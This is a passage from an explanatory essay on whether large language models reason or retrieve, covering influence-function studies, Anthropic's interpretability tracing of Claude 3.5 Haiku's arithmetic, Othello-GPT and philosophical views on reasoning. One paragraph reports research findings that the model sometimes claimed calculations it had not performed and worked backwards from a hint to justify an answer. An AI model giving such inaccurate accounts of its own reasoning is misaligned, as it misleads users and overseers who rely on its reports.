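Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log probability of the answer, and L is the loss on document x, which is low when the model predicts the document's text well. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Read from right to left, the formula gives how a little more training on x would shift the weights, then how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

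*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. Ranking the whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computing as training the model, so the researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

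For the factual questions, the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for mathematics usually worked through similar problems or showed how to solve them, often with a formula or code. A document that influenced one slope calculation also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, while most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents.

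Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models were applying procedures and not retrieving solutions. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. But for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the answers to individual steps, and the documents containing them had little influence. This explanation is therefore unlikely for such simple problems. However, the researchers chose tasks that the models already did well, and they accept that a model can still retrieve a solution it has seen often enough.

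The procedures were also narrow. Documents that influenced slope problems did not have a similar influence on linear equations. These results suggest that the models learned a general method for slopes from texts about slopes, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could handle an unfamiliar type of problem.

Later studies suggest that a method relying on gradients (the ∇L in the formula) may match documents by layout. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the same questions into several answer formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice, and compared their gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format were clearly similar, at about 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical. For the same benchmark in different types of format, the similarity was about zero. This doesn't refute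 the earlier result, because Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure without H and applied it to benchmark questions with their answers, not to the documents from the first phase of training that Ruis and colleagues traced. Ruis and colleagues had also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. They mostly found no shared influence, although formatting did explain some of the influence.

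Documents of a particular kind can influence a model's answers without improving them. Ruis and colleagues found a surprising amount of code among the documents that made mathematical answers more probable, but also among those that made them less probable. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers trained models from scratch with and without code. With the total amount of training held constant, code competed with mathematical reasoning instead of supporting it.

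Experiments that change the training data give firmer answers than estimates do. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to edit selected documents, train an open model on the edited text and see whether its answers change. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better if they first trained on abstract procedures, which fits the idea that models can learn a procedure separately from any particular facts. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a closed model, because companies keep the training data and weights private.

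### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known study of the inner workings of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model that imitates much of the original's computation with 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others for a given question, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and observing whether its output changed as expected.

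When Claude added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, two paths ran at the same time:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combined the two. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92.

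The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the researchers found no sign of it in the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, Claude learned its explanation separately from its method, and was not lying when it gave it.

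The method is hard to classify as recall, a shortcut or a general method. Claude had memorised the sums of single digits, as most people do, and estimated the rest, but it used the same parts in very different contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year of volume 36 from the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A memorised list of sums would be of little use in a citation, so this is good evidence that the skill carries over to other contexts.

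Internal measurements can also help show whether a model has made up the steps it reports. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

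### A general method and a patchwork of rules

A clearer case of a general method comes from an experiment that Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Researchers trained a small model to follow chains of assignments in short programs. For example, if *a* is 5, *b* is *a* and *c* is *b*, the correct answer for *c* is 5. Early in training the model relied on rough shortcuts, but it later developed a mechanism that passed the value along the chain, whatever the names and numbers were. The researchers confirmed this by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers. They needed this test because finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

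Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, looked at first like another such case. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed its record of one square, its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Closer study suggested that the model had no single consistent procedure for tracking the board. It had learned many local rules, some of them contradictory, and combined them into a prediction that was usually right. An examiner who only counted legal moves could easily have credited the model with the rules of Othello. Knowing about the local rules gives an examiner reason to test positions where they disagree.

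A model may both reason through intermediate steps and use a shortcut to answer the same question. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin and operated alongside the two steps.

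These findings cover very little. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. Even in those examples, they saw only a fraction of the computation, partly through a substitute model that doesn't exactly match the real one. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words for one answer. The findings also come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024, and two small models built for research. Researchers would have to repeat the work to learn how the leading models of late 2026 add numbers.

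Even a complete account of the mechanism would not settle whether it amounts to reasoning, because philosophers disagree about what reasoning requires, and no measurement can decide which standard is right. In the most demanding view that Millière and Buckner review, a reasoner must take its premises to justify its conclusion, which presupposes that it has beliefs. Another view requires only that it apply a rule in the same way whatever the subject, as a logician does with "if P then Q". The most permissive views also accept generalisable rules of thumb that work on something like a mental map. The small model that followed chains of assignments probably meets the second standard but not the first.

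### Does the mechanism matter?

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that there are hard limits to what we can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that researchers should study mechanisms instead of chasing high scores. He and Buckner argue that behaviour can mislead because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Well-controlled tests can reveal some of these cases, and evidence from inside the model can reveal more, so they recommend using both. They also warn against deciding this from the training method alone.

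The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in work from 2025 that Millière and Buckner discuss. People reliably recognise when somebody is answering a question without studying brains. Cappelen and Dever argue that the same everyday practice justifies saying that language models answer questions. They also argue that it justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to the models, since only something that has these can answer a question. In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues relied on a similar comparison with people.

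Judging people by their behaviour relies on background knowledge that doesn't carry over to machines, as Block's example showed. The comparison with people is still partly fair, since we don't ask how a colleague's brain works before accepting that they answered a question. Cappelen and Dever may be right that people can properly say a model answered theirs. Even so, the model may have used a method that won't work on a less familiar question, and an examiner usually wants to know whether it will.

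For that purpose, a mechanism matters when it helps to predict answers that nobody has tested. The two paths that Claude used for addition suggest that if the size estimate is off by more than five, the answer should have the right last digit but be wrong by exactly ten. The bookkeeper could search for such errors among sums that the model does without writing out steps, and would then have behavioural evidence too. If the model has been tested on several thousand typical invoices and its error rate is low enough, the bookkeeper may not need to know about the paths. The case for looking inside the model is stronger when the claim is broad or when failures would be rare but serious. Only the developer can look inside most leading models because outside researchers don't have the weights, as Nwadike and colleagues point out.
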